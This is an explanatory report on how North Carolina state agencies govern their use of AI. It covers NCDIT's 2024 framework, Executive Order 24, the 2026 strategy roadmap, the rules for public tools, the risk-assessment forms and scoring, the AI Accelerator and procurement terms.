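# North Carolina's Responsible AI Principles and the Adoption of AI by State Agencies

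## The 2024 framework, its seven principles and the officials responsible

The *North Carolina State Government Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2024), or the Framework, sets the rules under which state agencies choose, test and use artificial intelligence (AI). The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (NCDIT), which sets security and privacy standards for the state's computer systems, published it on August 21, 2024. NCDIT's secretary is a member of the governor's cabinet and also the State Chief Information Officer (State CIO). The Framework has seven principles and two standing requirements: an agency must keep an inventory of its AI tools, and it must assess their risks with the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body. The policy takes up four of the document's 15 pages, and the rest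 contain a glossary, a reprint of the core of NIST's framework and a reading list.

NCDIT calls the Framework "a living document". Since its release, Governor Josh Stein has given some departments further duties by executive order, and an advisory council has drawn up a statewide strategy.

NCDIT built the principles on two earlier documents. One is the Fair Information Practice Principles, general rules for handling personal data that the state adopted in May 2022. Such rules date back to a 1973 report on computerized records by advisers to the US government. Under them, an organization should collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, keep that data accurate and secure, and be open about what it holds. These rules cover the data used by an AI system better than they cover the system's output.

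The other is the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. It lists five protections: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. NCDIT reused some of its wording nearly unchanged. The Blueprint says that systems "should" undergo testing before deployment, risk mitigation and ongoing monitoring; NCDIT changed "should" to "must". The Blueprint would also let people opt out of an automated system, where appropriate, and deal with a person instead, but none of North Carolina's seven principles offers that choice.

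### What the seven principles require

Agencies "must follow" the principles when they consider designing, developing, acquiring or using AI. But NCDIT included both obligations and recommendations in the principles, and agencies have to tell them apart by the verbs.

| Principle | Duties ("must", "shall", "required") | Recommendations ("should") and other wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-centered | Keep human oversight over all development, deployment and use of AI | Use AI for the public good; through oversight, prevent harm to people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services |
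| 2. Transparency and explainability | Give notice to the people whom the AI may affect | Write the notice in plain language; explain why the agency uses the system, what data it involves, how it contributes to outcomes and how to trace errors |
| 3. Security and resiliency | Test before deployment, identify and reduce risks, and keep monitoring, so as to show that the system is safe and effective | Systems "need to" undergo assessment for resilience to attack, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility |
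| 4. Data privacy and governance | Respect privacy and the Fair Information Practice Principles from development to decommissioning | Make privacy the default; control access to data; attend to data quality |
| 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | None | Consult diverse communities and experts; make systems accessible to all; AI "needs to" be equitable and control for bias |
| 6. Auditing and accountability | Answer for safeguards; monitor, audit and document compliance with them; train the staff responsible for AI | None |
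| 7. Workforce empowerment | None | A general statement that training, guidance and collaboration empower staff |

The glossary defines "hallucination" and "AI prompt" but none of these verbs. In ordinary drafting, "must" and "shall" impose a duty, while "should" describes what a careful agency does unless it has a reason not to. "Need to" could mean either. The ambiguity matters most for fairness, because the instruction to control for discriminatory bias uses no stronger verb. It also affects the instruction, repeated on NCDIT's website, that agencies "need to ensure" regular testing of their AI applications against all seven principles.

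The Division of Employment Security launched an AI chatbot in 2025 to help residents submit unemployment claims, according to the *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap*, the 2026 strategy from the North Carolina AI Leadership Council, which advises the governor. Suppose another agency sets up a similar chatbot.

The duty of notice requires the agency to tell claimants that it is using AI. A single line at the top of the chat window, stating that the assistant is automated, would arguably satisfy it. The recommended notice would also explain why the agency uses a chatbot, what information the chatbot draws on, whether anything the claimant types can affect the claim, and how someone could trace a mistake. If the chatbot gave the wrong filing deadline, a claimant who had seen only the one-line notice might never connect the missed deadline to the software. The fuller notice would tell the claimant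 where the advice came from and commit the agency to being able to find out what went wrong.

Human oversight is harder to define because NCDIT requires it for every use of AI without stating how much is enough. A supervisor who reads a weekly sample of conversations and can take the chatbot offline is exercising oversight. So is a clerk who approves each answer before it goes out, though the agency would then gain little from using a chatbot. It seems sensible to base the amount of oversight on the effect on the claimant, so that sampling is enough when the chatbot explains a form, but a person reviews the file and makes the decision when a claim is refused. NCDIT did not make this distinction in 2024. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council proposed it in 2026, recommending that AI systems never make the final determination on benefits and setting a target date of March 2027.

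The remaining principles vary in how much they require of the agency running the chatbot. The agency must test the chatbot before launch, presumably on questions staff can already answer, and monitor it afterward. It must also document its safeguards, audit compliance with them, and train both the staff who bought the chatbot and those who run it. Claimants will type in Social Security numbers and reasons for losing a job, so the Fair Information Practice Principles limit what the agency may keep and who may read it. Consulting Spanish speakers or people who use screen readers is recommended but not required. The workforce principle sets out no specific steps for the agency to take for its call-center employees.

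NCDIT also recommends that agencies have mechanisms to modify, replace or switch off an AI application whose performance departs from its intended use or from the principles.

### Scope and legal force

NCDIT defined the Framework's scope broadly and a little inconsistently. The opening sentence applies it to "the use of all AI by State Agencies". The second is narrower and concerns systems that could affect North Carolinians' rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. The third covers all AI that agencies design, develop, acquire or use, unless a law excludes it. It would be risky for an agency to rely on the second sentence to exempt a purely internal tool, such as one that sorts its own email, because the other two sentences are broader.

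Several kinds of system are plainly inside:

- AI that an agency already used in August 2024, as well as anything it adopts later
- AI features inside a larger application, as well as stand-alone products
- AI that contractors develop for an agency, including the data that trains it and the outputs that support decisions
- AI that an agency buys

The Framework does not cover basic AI inside common commercial products. NCDIT gives two examples, predictive text in a word processor and a map application that changes a route because of traffic, and adds that other law and policy still govern their use. It offers no test for "basic", so agencies have to judge how to classify office software that can draft whole documents. Such a drafting assistant is much closer to the embedded AI that the Framework covers than to predictive text.

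NCDIT cites section 143B-1376 of the state's General Statutes as its authority. The section makes the State CIO responsible for the security and privacy of all state information technology systems and their data, and directs the CIO to set a statewide standard for both. The principles on security and privacy clearly fall within that power, but those on fairness and the workforce are less closely related to it.

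Three clauses limit the Framework. It does not reduce the legal authority of a department or its head. Agencies implement it "subject to the availability of appropriations", so an agency can cite a lack of money as its reason for not doing continuous monitoring. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the state, its agencies or its employees. A benefits claimant who was misled by a chatbot and never received a notice could not sue under the Framework and would need some other law, such as one on benefit appeals or discrimination. NCDIT sets no penalty for an agency that ignores the principles, so compliance depends on administrative pressure.

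North Carolina's voters elect several department heads separately from the governor, including the attorney general, the state auditor and the state treasurer, which complicates the question of whether the rules apply to every department. NCDIT adopted the statutory definition of "state agency" in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Definitions; scope; exemptions*, section 143B-1320, which covers any agency, department, board, office, officer or official of the state. The definition excludes the legislature, the courts, the Community Colleges System Office and the University of North Carolina, but it makes no exception for elected officials. On the definition alone, the Framework covers all the departments they head.

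A later subsection of the same statute exempts the Office of the State Auditor, the Department of State Treasurer, the State Board of Elections and the State Highway Patrol from the whole article on NCDIT, including the State CIO's security and privacy powers, unless another law specifically provides otherwise. These bodies may opt in to NCDIT's programs and services in writing. So although the Treasurer's department meets the definition of a state agency that NCDIT borrowed, the powers behind the Framework generally do not extend to it. The subsection does not exempt the attorney general's Department of Justice. Legislators amended the section through five laws in 2025, so the current list does not show which offices were exempt at the start of that year. Any state agency may also ask the State CIO in writing for permission to deviate from the article.

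Governor Stein's Executive Order 24, signed on September 2, 2025, covers fewer departments than the Framework. Among state agencies, the order's full text, the North Carolina Governor's Office's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence That Benefits All North Carolinians* (2025), imposes duties only on Cabinet agencies, whose heads answer to the governor. Other state agencies are "encouraged, but not required" to submit proposals for using AI. A department led by an elected official can therefore fall under the Framework but have no obligations under the order.

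### Who is responsible

The Framework makes "users of AI" accountable for safeguards but does not name the agency position responsible for them. NCDIT assigned guidance on risk assessment to its Enterprise Security and Risk Management Office and its Office of Privacy and Data Protection. For the Framework's first seven months, NCDIT had no executive dedicated to AI governance.

I-Sah Hsieh was North Carolina's first artificial intelligence governance and policy executive. He came from the analytics software company SAS, where he had spent 20 years, nearly eight of them as principal social innovation manager. Government Technology, in *North Carolina Hires Its First AI Governance and Policy Exec*, reported that he would start at the end of March 2025 and would establish and oversee AI governance for NCDIT and the state agencies. NCDIT (2025) formally announced the appointment on April 25.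 He has since become Deputy Secretary for AI and Policy. His NCDIT staff profile, *I-Sah Hsieh*, describes much the same duties, establishing and overseeing the governance framework and AI policies for the department and state agencies. The secretary, as State CIO, still has the legal power to set statewide security and privacy standards.

Executive Order 24 requires each Cabinet agency to set up an AI Oversight Team of at least four members to lead its AI work. As far as practicable, the team should combine business, policy and technical expertise, including knowledge of privacy and cybersecurity. Each agency had 180 days, until March 1, 2026, to propose at least three uses of AI to the AI Accelerator, a testing program within NCDIT. The order sets no deadline for forming the teams and gives them no express power to stop a project. Each team must both come up with AI projects and check them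 against state rules, and these duties can conflict.

The order also requires NCDIT, through the Accelerator, to write a further governance framework, define which uses are high-risk and publish information about them. The order expires at the end of 2028 unless a governor rescinds it sooner, though the Accelerator may continue without it.

The order also created the AI Leadership Council to advise the governor, with at least 25 members from government, business, universities and other groups. The secretaries of information technology and commerce co-chair it. Teena Piccione was secretary of information technology when NCDIT (2025) reported on the new council on November 6, 2025. By June 9, 2026, Nate Denny had taken over the post, which includes the roles of State CIO and council co-chair. That day he told the council that AI governance and strategy were among NCDIT's top four priorities.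 The meeting's agenda included a vote to adopt the council's strategy.

### The 2026 Roadmap and its principles

NCDIT (2026) released that strategy, the Roadmap, on July 1, 2026. It has 17 goals under three headings (Protect, Prepare and Transform) and 25 recommendations, each with owners and a completion date between September 2026 and December 2028. It is advice to the governor and does not bind any agency. The co-chairs, Denny and Commerce Secretary Lee Lilley, wrote in their opening letter that most of the recommendations would require the state to realign existing funds or find new ones.

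The council adopted its own seven principles, separate from NCDIT's: leadership in trustworthy AI; AI literacy; workforce empowerment; explainability, interpretability, accountability and transparency; security and resilience; privacy and governance; and fairness and protection of civil liberties. Both lists cover security, privacy, fairness, transparency and the workforce, but NCDIT wrote its principles for agencies that use AI, while the council wrote its own to guide recommendations for the whole state. The council's list therefore starts with leadership, which includes attracting investment and talent, followed by AI literacy, which covers what every resident should understand about the technology.

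The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's list also differs from NCDIT's in substance. Human oversight, NCDIT's first principle, is not a separate item on the council's list and appears only in particular recommendations, such as the one on benefits. The council's fairness principle omits consultation with diverse communities. The council adds that people should be able to challenge outcomes, which NCDIT's seven principles do not provide for, and that technology should augment workers and not replace them, where NCDIT called only for training and guidance. The 2024 list is still the one to consult for an agency's present duties, since the council itself cites NCDIT's principles as the ones that guide agencies.

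The council found that agencies were relying on traditional data and security frameworks to guide their use of AI, and that these do not address the problems particular to AI. This was nearly two years after NCDIT had told every agency to use NIST's AI framework. The council gave no figures and named no agencies, so the extent of the problem is unclear, but two cabinet secretaries put their names to the finding. The council recommended minimum statewide standards by September 2026. That month, NCDIT's *Secure State AI Use* (2026) described an AI Governance Playbook that the department was preparing to launch, with minimum requirements and a seven-step process for agencies.

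The council also found that the leaders on the agencies' oversight teams hold several roles at once, and that none of them works solely on AI oversight. It proposes an AI liaison in each Cabinet agency, who would spend at least half of their working time on AI oversight and move toward full time as the agency uses more AI. The liaison would keep the agency's inventory, help the oversight team monitor approved tools, be the main contact for concerns, and have enough authority to enforce the standards. The target date is December 2027. The proposal again does not cover departments under separately elected officials.

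Other states have similar trouble. In November 2026 the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) published a survey of the officials who lead on AI in 33 states and territories. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* that 97% of respondents had AI policies or guidance in their state and 83% had a process for reviewing proposed uses. Fewer had the means to carry these out. Although 72% had jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies, only 44% could set statewide AI policy on their own, another 16% shared that power, and just over half could enforce compliance. The survey also found that 56% had no dedicated AI budget, 75% named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges, and 76% were the first to hold their role in its present form.

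These national totals do not show how North Carolina compares, but the state shows a similar pattern. It has published principles, appointed a senior official and created review teams, and its own council reports that the teams' members have other jobs. NASCIO recommends that chief AI officers have full authority to set and enforce standards statewide, partly to spare agencies the burden. North Carolina's council would place more of the enforcement inside each agency, with a liaison who may work on AI only half the week.

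## Assessing an AI system's risk before it is used

A state agency that wants to license, buy or build an AI system must put it through a privacy screening and a risk assessment. If staff want to use a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, a statewide policy instead limits what they may type into it.

The same product can fall under different routes. NCDIT's *Use of Publicly Available Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) defines a public tool as one that the state does not procure, license or manage. NCDIT's *New State Policy Sets Clear, Secure Standards for Employee Use* (2026) lists Microsoft Copilot as a public tool, along with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But NCDIT's own employees use Copilot through their Microsoft 365 work accounts, according to NCDIT's *The Do’s and Don’ts of Using Artificial Intelligence Responsibly and Safely*. Agency-licensed versions have passed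 the state's privacy and security checks, so employees need to know which account they are using.

### Rules for public tools

NCDIT published the policy on February 2, 2026, and revised it on April 14 to update the classes of data and make clear that agencies may set stricter rules but not looser ones. The current version, 1.1, applies to the same broad group of state agencies as the Framework.

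The state sorts its data into four classes. Employees may share only public data with a public tool, whether typed or uploaded in a file. NCDIT treats anything they enter as released to the public, and its *State Employee Tips for Using Generative AI* adds that the state's public records law applies to these entries.

| Class | Examples | Allowed in a public tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Job postings, final press releases, published policies, employee pay | Yes |
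| Internal | Unpublished drafts, work schedules, internal training materials, home addresses | No |
| Confidential | Personnel records other than pay, budget information, source code | No, though code has its own rule |
| Restricted | Tax, health and criminal justice records, personal information | No |

NCDIT also explicitly bans personal information, but the law defines it narrowly, as a person's name combined with identifying information such as a Social Security number. A home address alone may not qualify. The ban on Internal data covers the address anyway, so in practice the data classes protect more information than the separate rule on personal information does.

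More employees will probably break the rule on drafts by mistake. NCDIT encourages employees to use AI to draft documents and summarize reports, yet it classifies an unpublished press release as Internal. An employee may therefore ask ChatGPT to write a first draft from published facts, but may not paste in the department's own draft and ask for a better opening paragraph.

Employees need prior approval from both their agency's chief information officer and its security liaison before they enter existing state code or proprietary code. This appears to conflict with the table of data classes, which classifies source code as Confidential and bans Confidential data without exception. The specific rule on code presumably prevails. An older guidance page, NCDIT's *What is Publicly Available Generative AI?*, requires written approval from NCDIT's Enterprise Security and Risk Management Office (the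 security office) before employees enter any code. A cautious programmer would therefore ask the chief information officer, the security liaison and the security office.

Before using a public tool for work, employees must complete any state and agency training, register with their state email address and check that the state has not listed the tool as high-risk. They may not share a login, and they need the security office's approval to download a tool onto a state device. They must tell their supervisor and their agency's security liaison about any concern, and follow the state's incident procedures if they suspect a breach. Employees who violate these rules can be dismissed, sued or prosecuted, which is a clearer sanction than a department faces for never assessing its systems.

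The policy's own list of requirements omits two important practices, checking AI output and disclosing the use of AI. Under NCDIT's guidance, which the policy directs employees to review regularly, staff should verify everything a tool produces and disclose when AI substantially drafted a document. The older guidance page more specifically calls for a citation with the tool's name, model type and version, placed in a footnote, endnote, header or footer if the document is for the public.

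NCDIT leaves daily supervision to each agency's AI oversight committee, which must write any agency-specific rules and ensure that employees follow the policy. Only Cabinet agencies must have such a committee, and it is unclear who does this work in other agencies. There is little evidence about agencies' own rules. The News & Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, asked every state agency in September 2025 for records on its AI tools and guidelines. Government Technology reported that by April 2026 only the treasurer's department, the Department of Public Instruction and the Department of Agriculture had supplied any. Some others, including the Department of Labor, said they had none.

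### The Privacy Threshold Analysis

An agency that will run an AI system itself first fills out a form called the Privacy Threshold Analysis, describing the project, how it will use AI and how that use fits the state's seven principles. NCDIT uses the answers to analyze privacy risk and to keep a record for later audits. Reviewers also work through a questionnaire on AI and generative AI that the Office of Privacy and Data Protection (the privacy office) had developed by January 2025, according to NCDIT's *Privacy's Role in AI Governance* (2025). Agencies are supposed to establish how a system will collect, process, store and share state data, whether that matches the state's purpose for holding the data, and how any vendor handles it.

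NCDIT's *AB103* (2023), a training guide, sets out who does what:

1. The system's business owner, or someone the owner designates, completes the form with the agency's security officer.
2. The agency's security office approves it and sends it to NCDIT's security office.
3. NCDIT's security office approves it or works with the agency to correct it.

The approved form is the state's official determination of whether the system is privacy-sensitive and whether it needs more documentation and security controls. This documentation may include a Privacy Impact Assessment, a fuller study of how the system handles personal data. Agencies generally need the threshold analysis before any system containing state data goes live. The analysis expires after a year, or sooner if the system's environment or security changes. Replacing the model behind a vendor's chatbot would arguably count as such a change,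 but the guide is older than the Framework and does not cover AI. NCDIT has also renamed its data classes since the guide was written, so agencies should check the current procedure.

The analysis is a good way to find out whether a chatbot will receive Social Security numbers, but it is much less useful for catching a wrong filing deadline, because a false answer about a public rule may not involve anyone's personal data.

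### NIST's four functions

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers that second kind of failure. NCDIT requires agencies to use it before they deploy a system and on a continuing basis afterward. NIST lists 72 outcomes that an organization should achieve, under four functions. For a chatbot that answers questions about benefits, one action under each might be:

- **Govern:** The agency records in writing who is responsible for the chatbot and who can take it offline.
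- **Map:** Staff write down which questions the chatbot cannot answer reliably, and what a claimant might lose by acting on a wrong answer.
- **Measure:** Staff test it on questions that claimants have actually asked, under conditions close to real use, and record the error rate.
- **Manage:** A named official uses the results to decide whether to launch, and plans how to switch the chatbot off if it later performs badly.

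NCDIT reprinted the outcomes in an appendix as "a starting point," but neither it nor NIST set pass marks for them. One outcome is that a system's remaining risk does not exceed the organization's risk tolerance, and another is that the organization determines and documents that tolerance. An agency that would accept one wrong answer in 20 and an agency that would accept one in 200 could both meet these outcomes with the same chatbot. This flexibility is reasonable in a framework for every kind of organization, but a claimant learns very little about how well the chatbot works from an agency's statement that it used the NIST framework.

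The appendix contains version 1.0 of NIST's framework, from January 2023. NCDIT warned that NIST would keep updating the framework and told agencies always to consult NIST for the current version. The requirement doesn't specify a version, so an agency should follow NIST's current text wherever it differs from the appendix. NCDIT also recommends NIST's companion playbook, which suggests ways to achieve each of the framework's outcomes.

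### The AI Impact Assessment

NCDIT's *Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* (2026) gives agencies a form with points, a risk level and a decision, which NIST had not provided. The privacy office issued version 1.0 on February 2, 2026, the same day as the policy on public tools. Agencies "must use" the form before deployment and continue to use it afterward, and the instructions do not exempt low-risk systems. The form's four sections roughly follow NIST's four functions.

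| Section | What the agency reports | What earns 7 to 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance and accountability | System owner, applicable statutes, risk tolerance, any review board | Clear governance, roles and accountability |
| 2. System and data mapping | Purpose, rejected alternatives, data sources, who makes the decision now | Documented purposes; clearly described data types and sources |
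| 3. Testing and evaluation | Privacy forms, fairness tests by group, stress tests, error rates | Evaluation over the full lifecycle, bias mitigation, transparency |
| 4. Mitigation and monitoring | Fixes for problems such as hallucinations, monitoring plan, incident plan, triggers for reassessment | Continuous monitoring and a clear, attached mitigation strategy |

The agency's privacy or security liaison has to complete the first section. NCDIT does not assign the other three to anyone in particular, but tells agencies to involve their privacy, security, legal and technical teams. The agency then sends the form to the privacy office, which gives each section a score from 0 to 10. Partial documentation earns 4 to 6 points, and little or none earns 0 to 3. The total leads to a decision:

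- 0 to 20 points: high risk, not approved
- 21 to 35 points: moderate risk, approved with mitigations
- 36 to 50 points: low risk, approved

The risk bands do not fit the form, which has four sections worth 10 points each and so a maximum score of 40. An agency must average nine points per section to reach the low-risk band. The bands would suit a form with five sections, and NCDIT does not explain the discrepancy.

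The scoring rules also set no minimum for any one section. An agency with full marks for three sections and zero for testing would score 30 points, enough for approval with mitigations. Yet NCDIT describes a system in the lowest testing band as having no privacy analysis and no information on fairness, bias, rights or safety. Reviewers could still refuse such a system, but the scoring rules would not require them to.

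Separately from the points, reviewers rate the system as low, moderate or high on three dimensions. Impact level is the possible damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, as defined in the federal security standard FIPS 199. Data sensitivity depends on the type of data, such as health records. Use case criticality is how much public services, safety or decisions depend on the system. The highest of the three ratings becomes the overall risk level. NCDIT does not define the levels for data sensitivity or criticality.

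The form's last page has room for one overall rating, one decision and any mitigations the agency must carry out. Four officials sign it: the State Chief Privacy Officer, an information security officer, a privacy liaison and a records liaison. The form has no procedure for when one of them declines to sign.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, an agency submits a chatbot that explains unemployment benefits. Reviewers rate its impact level moderate, because wrong answers or an outage would delay claims but staff could still process them. They rate data sensitivity high, because claimants will type in Social Security numbers. They rate criticality moderate, because the chatbot gives advice and a person decides each claim. The overall level is high because one of the three dimensions is high.

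The agency has prepared carefully. It has completed its privacy forms, measured the chatbot's error rate and compared its accuracy in English and Spanish, but it has not compared accuracy across any other groups. Two reviewers score the same file.

| Section | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 10 | 10 |
| System and data mapping | 9 | 9 |
| Testing and evaluation | 9 | 6 |
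| Mitigation and monitoring | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **37** | **34** |
| **Result from the points** | Low risk, approved | Moderate risk, approved with mitigations |
| **Result from the three dimensions** | High risk | High risk |

Reviewer A considers the testing thorough for a chatbot that only gives advice. Reviewer B thinks a fairness test in two languages falls short of "full lifecycle evaluation". The rubric supports either view, and the three-point gap in their scores changes the decision.

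Reviewers could also disagree about how to rate the dimensions. If the agency installs a filter that deletes Social Security numbers before the chatbot processes them, one reviewer might lower data sensitivity to moderate, which would lower the overall level. Another might keep it high because filters can miss some numbers. A third might rate criticality high because a claimant who misses a deadline could lose several weeks of income. If data sensitivity is already high, the criticality rating would not change the overall level, although the risk of lost income is probably the most important concern for claimants.

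Reviewer A's file is both low-risk and high-risk because the two results measure different things. The points are given mostly for documentation and safeguards, so they measure how well the agency has prepared. The three dimensions measure how much could go wrong. However, NCDIT uses the words "low", "moderate" and "high" for both results and has no rule for combining them.

Read literally, the form would bar agencies from using AI on tax or health records, however good their safeguards, because any system with highly sensitive data is high-risk and the decision table pairs "High" with "Not Approved". NCDIT is very unlikely to have intended this. The form has a box for the training staff need before using a medium- or high-risk system, which makes sense only if some high-risk systems go into use. Executive Order 24 also provides for publishing high-risk uses. The most workable reading is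 that the three dimensions set the recorded risk level, while the points guide the approval decision. An agency would do well to get the privacy office's agreement to that reading before submitting a form.

Some of the most important answers have no stated effect on either result. The agency answers yes or no to whether the system affects people's rights or safety, and to whether there is a "human in the loop". NCDIT does not say what happens if the agency answers "no" to the second question, although the Framework's first principle is human oversight of every use of AI.

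### The proposed minimum standards

Five months after the privacy office issued this form, the North Carolina AI Leadership Council complained that agencies were relying on traditional data and security frameworks. Cherie Givens had earlier viewed those frameworks more favorably as the state's Chief Privacy Officer. In StateScoop's *States are working on AI*, she argued that privacy staff were well placed to govern AI because they already assessed risk, and that the state could easily adapt its existing reviews.

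The Impact Assessment gives each side some support. The privacy office runs it as an adapted privacy review, and it includes questions about bias, hallucinations and drift (a decline in a model's performance as conditions change) that an ordinary security review would leave out. But two of the three dimensions that set the risk level, impact and data sensitivity, come from information security. A chatbot that was often wrong but handled only public information could rate low on data sensitivity and perhaps on impact. Its risk level would then depend on criticality, the dimension with the least guidance.

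The council wants minimum standards that every AI system must meet before deployment and throughout its use. The standards would be tiered by risk, and each tier would have a mitigation plan that addresses bias, accuracy and how models degrade over time. Even the lowest tier would require continuing monitoring. The state would test products repeatedly for security flaws and reassess the risks twice a year. The Impact Assessment already sorts systems into three levels, but reviewers decide the mitigations for each level, so two agencies with similar chatbots could receive different conditions.

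NCDIT's AI Governance Playbook is to contain the minimum requirements, but NCDIT appeared not to have announced its launch by early December, after the council's September target had passed. Under the process NCDIT previewed in September, an agency would identify a possible use, measure its risk with a new AI Use Case Risk Evaluation, and then complete an AI Use-Case Risk Profile along with the privacy forms. It would then seek approval, record the system, put the required controls in place and monitor the results.

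NCDIT told agencies to begin measuring risk immediately, using a starter pack it had sent to all AI Oversight Teams. It did not say whether the new forms would replace the Impact Assessment. A second page on NCDIT's website, for an "AI Impact Assessment Policy", shows only an undated notice that the document is temporarily unavailable. An agency with a system to assess should ask the privacy office which form it currently accepts. In the meantime, the Framework's older requirement to use NIST's framework before and after deployment applies.

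## Buying, testing and recording AI tools

NCDIT's AI Accelerator lets a state agency try an AI product for free before buying it. Companies or universities build a prototype for the agency in about 60 days. An agency that wants to keep the product has to buy it through the state's ordinary competitive process and list it in its AI inventory.

### Testing an idea in the AI Accelerator

Any agency or state employee can propose a use of AI. On NCDIT's *AI Accelerator Internal Intake Form*, the proposer describes the problem, the people it affects and what would count as success. The form also asks for the problem's scale, for example in hours a week or dollars a year. One of NCDIT's examples of success is cutting each interaction with a resident from an hour to 15 minutes. The proposer also discloses whether the system would make or significantly influence decisions about people's rights, benefits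 or access to services, and describes what could go wrong. NCDIT suggests thinking about the headlines the project might produce.

The program's steering team judges proposals on NCDIT's published criteria. It considers whether the data exist and the agency can spare the staff (feasibility), how many people would benefit and whether the benefit would recur (impact), whether the agency has a baseline to compare against (measurability), and whether other agencies could reuse the result (scalability). NCDIT gives no points or weights, so an agency cannot tell whether a modest project with excellent data would beat an ambitious one with poor data. The criteria concentrate on benefits. They cover privacy, security and the ethical use of data, but not the harm that a wrong answer could do to a resident. The intake form covers that harm, but it is unclear how much the agency's response affects selection.

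If the steering team accepts a proposal, the agency's own chief information officer gives final approval. The agency must then supply a technical contact, a business contact and a member of its leadership for weekly meetings.

NCDIT limited the first phase to public data that the state classifies as low-risk, and it keeps proposals that need sensitive data in a backlog. In a second phase, according to NCDIT, agencies with more sensitive data would test on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. The first-phase limit applies to the project's data, not the project's consequences. An agency could test an unemployment chatbot on published rules and made-up questions to learn whether it gives the right filing deadline. The test would show little about how well the product protects Social Security numbers, so the agency would still need to complete the state's privacy forms and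 risk assessment before launch.

NCDIT's web pages describe each round as lasting 60 days, but the contract vendors sign, NCDIT's *State of North Carolina AI Accelerator Participation Agreement*, sets the length at about 60 business days, or 12 weeks. An agency should plan staff time around the longer figure.

### Vendor terms and the need for a bid

The state does not pay vendors to take part. NCDIT bars unsolicited sales pitches during the round and asks vendors to bring existing products they can adapt. Under the participation agreement, the vendor owns any new software it creates for the state, and the state gets a license to use, copy and modify it for its internal business. Either side can withdraw on five days' notice.

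The vendor needs the state's written approval to discuss its work publicly, but the state may publicize the work as it chooses. Outsiders therefore depend largely on NCDIT to learn how a test went.

Even if a prototype succeeds, the state must seek bids before buying a product. The steering team matches a vendor with an agency without comparing competitors' prices. The agreement confirms that the state awards IT contracts through competition, and it gives participants no preference in later purchases. The prototype also only shows that an idea can work. An agency would need a product that can handle real demand and comes with security, support and a price.

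The steering team can help the agency by adding the test findings to the purchasing documents. This saves work, but it could give an informal advantage to the company that built the prototype, which already knows the agency's problem and has built something close to the written requirements. An agency could reduce that advantage by sharing the test results with all bidders and specifying the accuracy it needs rather than the prototype's features.

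### Projects with published results

Carolina Public Press, a nonprofit news outlet, reported in fall 2025 that the Accelerator was soliciting ideas but that no project appeared to be underway. Governor Stein had signed the order creating the program only that September, so the lack of projects was not surprising. NCDIT declined several requests to interview its leaders and the Accelerator's staff. A spokesperson replied in writing that the immediate focus was on efficiency, so that state employees could return to a 40-hour week.

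The lack of detail that followed is more surprising. In February 2026, officials told lawmakers that a dozen agencies had submitted proposals and that some projects were active and saving staff time, according to Carolina Journal's *IT oversight meeting focuses on broadband, AI, cyber risks*, which names none of the projects. In April, *Maintaining Trust and Accountability in Government Technology* (Hungate, 2026) described how the program works, also without naming a project. The Accelerator later won a national award as State IT Innovation of the Year. *StateScoop 50 Awards Honor N.C. 911 Board Executive Director Pokey Harris* (Young) announced the award without naming a project or giving a measured result.

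NCDIT has promised to keep a list of case studies. It may publish write-ups of successful tests, but it plans to write up failed ones only for its records. A future public list could therefore make the program look more successful than it was.

The state has published results for at least one AI project, though it has not described it as an Accelerator project. NCDIT staff who support the Division of Marine Fisheries used generative AI to help rebuild a database of more than 30 million records, some dating to the 1960s. Only a handful of people understood the old code. NCDIT's *Cracking the Code* (2026) gives these results:

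- Converting a script took 10 hours, down from 120.
- Fixing a bug took two to three hours, down from two to three days.
- Staff could find information about 10 times faster and edit and verify data in half the time.
- The state saved an estimated $340,000 in consultant costs over two years, for AI licenses costing $600 a year.

These are large gains, and the task suits AI well because programmers can run the old and new scripts on the same records and compare the output. But the $340,000 is an estimate of spending that the state avoided, and the $600 does not include staff time. NCDIT announced the results along with an award to the team and gave no error rate for the converted code. The state uses the database in decisions about fishing and habitats, so an undetected mistake could affect those decisions.

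### Buying an AI product

The Framework covers AI features inside larger products as well as AI that an agency buys outright, so its duties can apply even when an agency did not set out to buy AI. For example, a vendor might add automatic summaries to case-management software that an agency already uses. The agency would need to assess the new feature, but the update may not involve a new tender, and purchasing staff might never see it.

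NCDIT announced in its review of the year, *2025* (2026), that it had created a framework for evaluating whether potential vendors follow the state's AI guidelines. The announcement does not include any questions, scores or minimum standards. *Navigating AI in IT Procurement*, an undated set of training slides by a state Department of Justice lawyer and two NCDIT officials (Clemmons, Robey and Briggs), gives more detailed advice, but it does not bind agencies.

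Clemmons and colleagues advise purchasing staff to start with how the agency will use the product, including whether residents will see its output and whether it will affect decisions that particular laws govern. Staff should then ask where the training data came from, whether the vendor keeps the agency's entries confidential and secure, and whether it uses them to train its model. They should also look for lawsuits and regulatory investigations involving the vendor.

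The slides include sample vendor terms, some of which conflict sharply with what the state wants.

| Issue | Sample vendor term | State's existing or suggested term |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | The customer may not enter it without the necessary rights and consents | The vendor keeps all state data confidential and secure (existing) |
| Training | The vendor may train its models on the customer's entries and the resulting output, within limits | The contract prohibits or limits such training (suggested) |
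| Accuracy | The product comes "as is", and the customer must verify all output | The vendor warrants that it will monitor the AI for accurate performance (suggested) |
| Infringement claims | The customer covers claims over what it enters | The vendor defends the state against claims over AI output (suggested) |

An agency with an unemployment chatbot could hardly accept the vendor's term on confidential data, because claimants will type in personal information even if the agency hasn't obtained their consent. The officials also suggest barring vendors from using AI in their work for the state without authorization, which would prevent a contractor from quietly using a chatbot to write a report.

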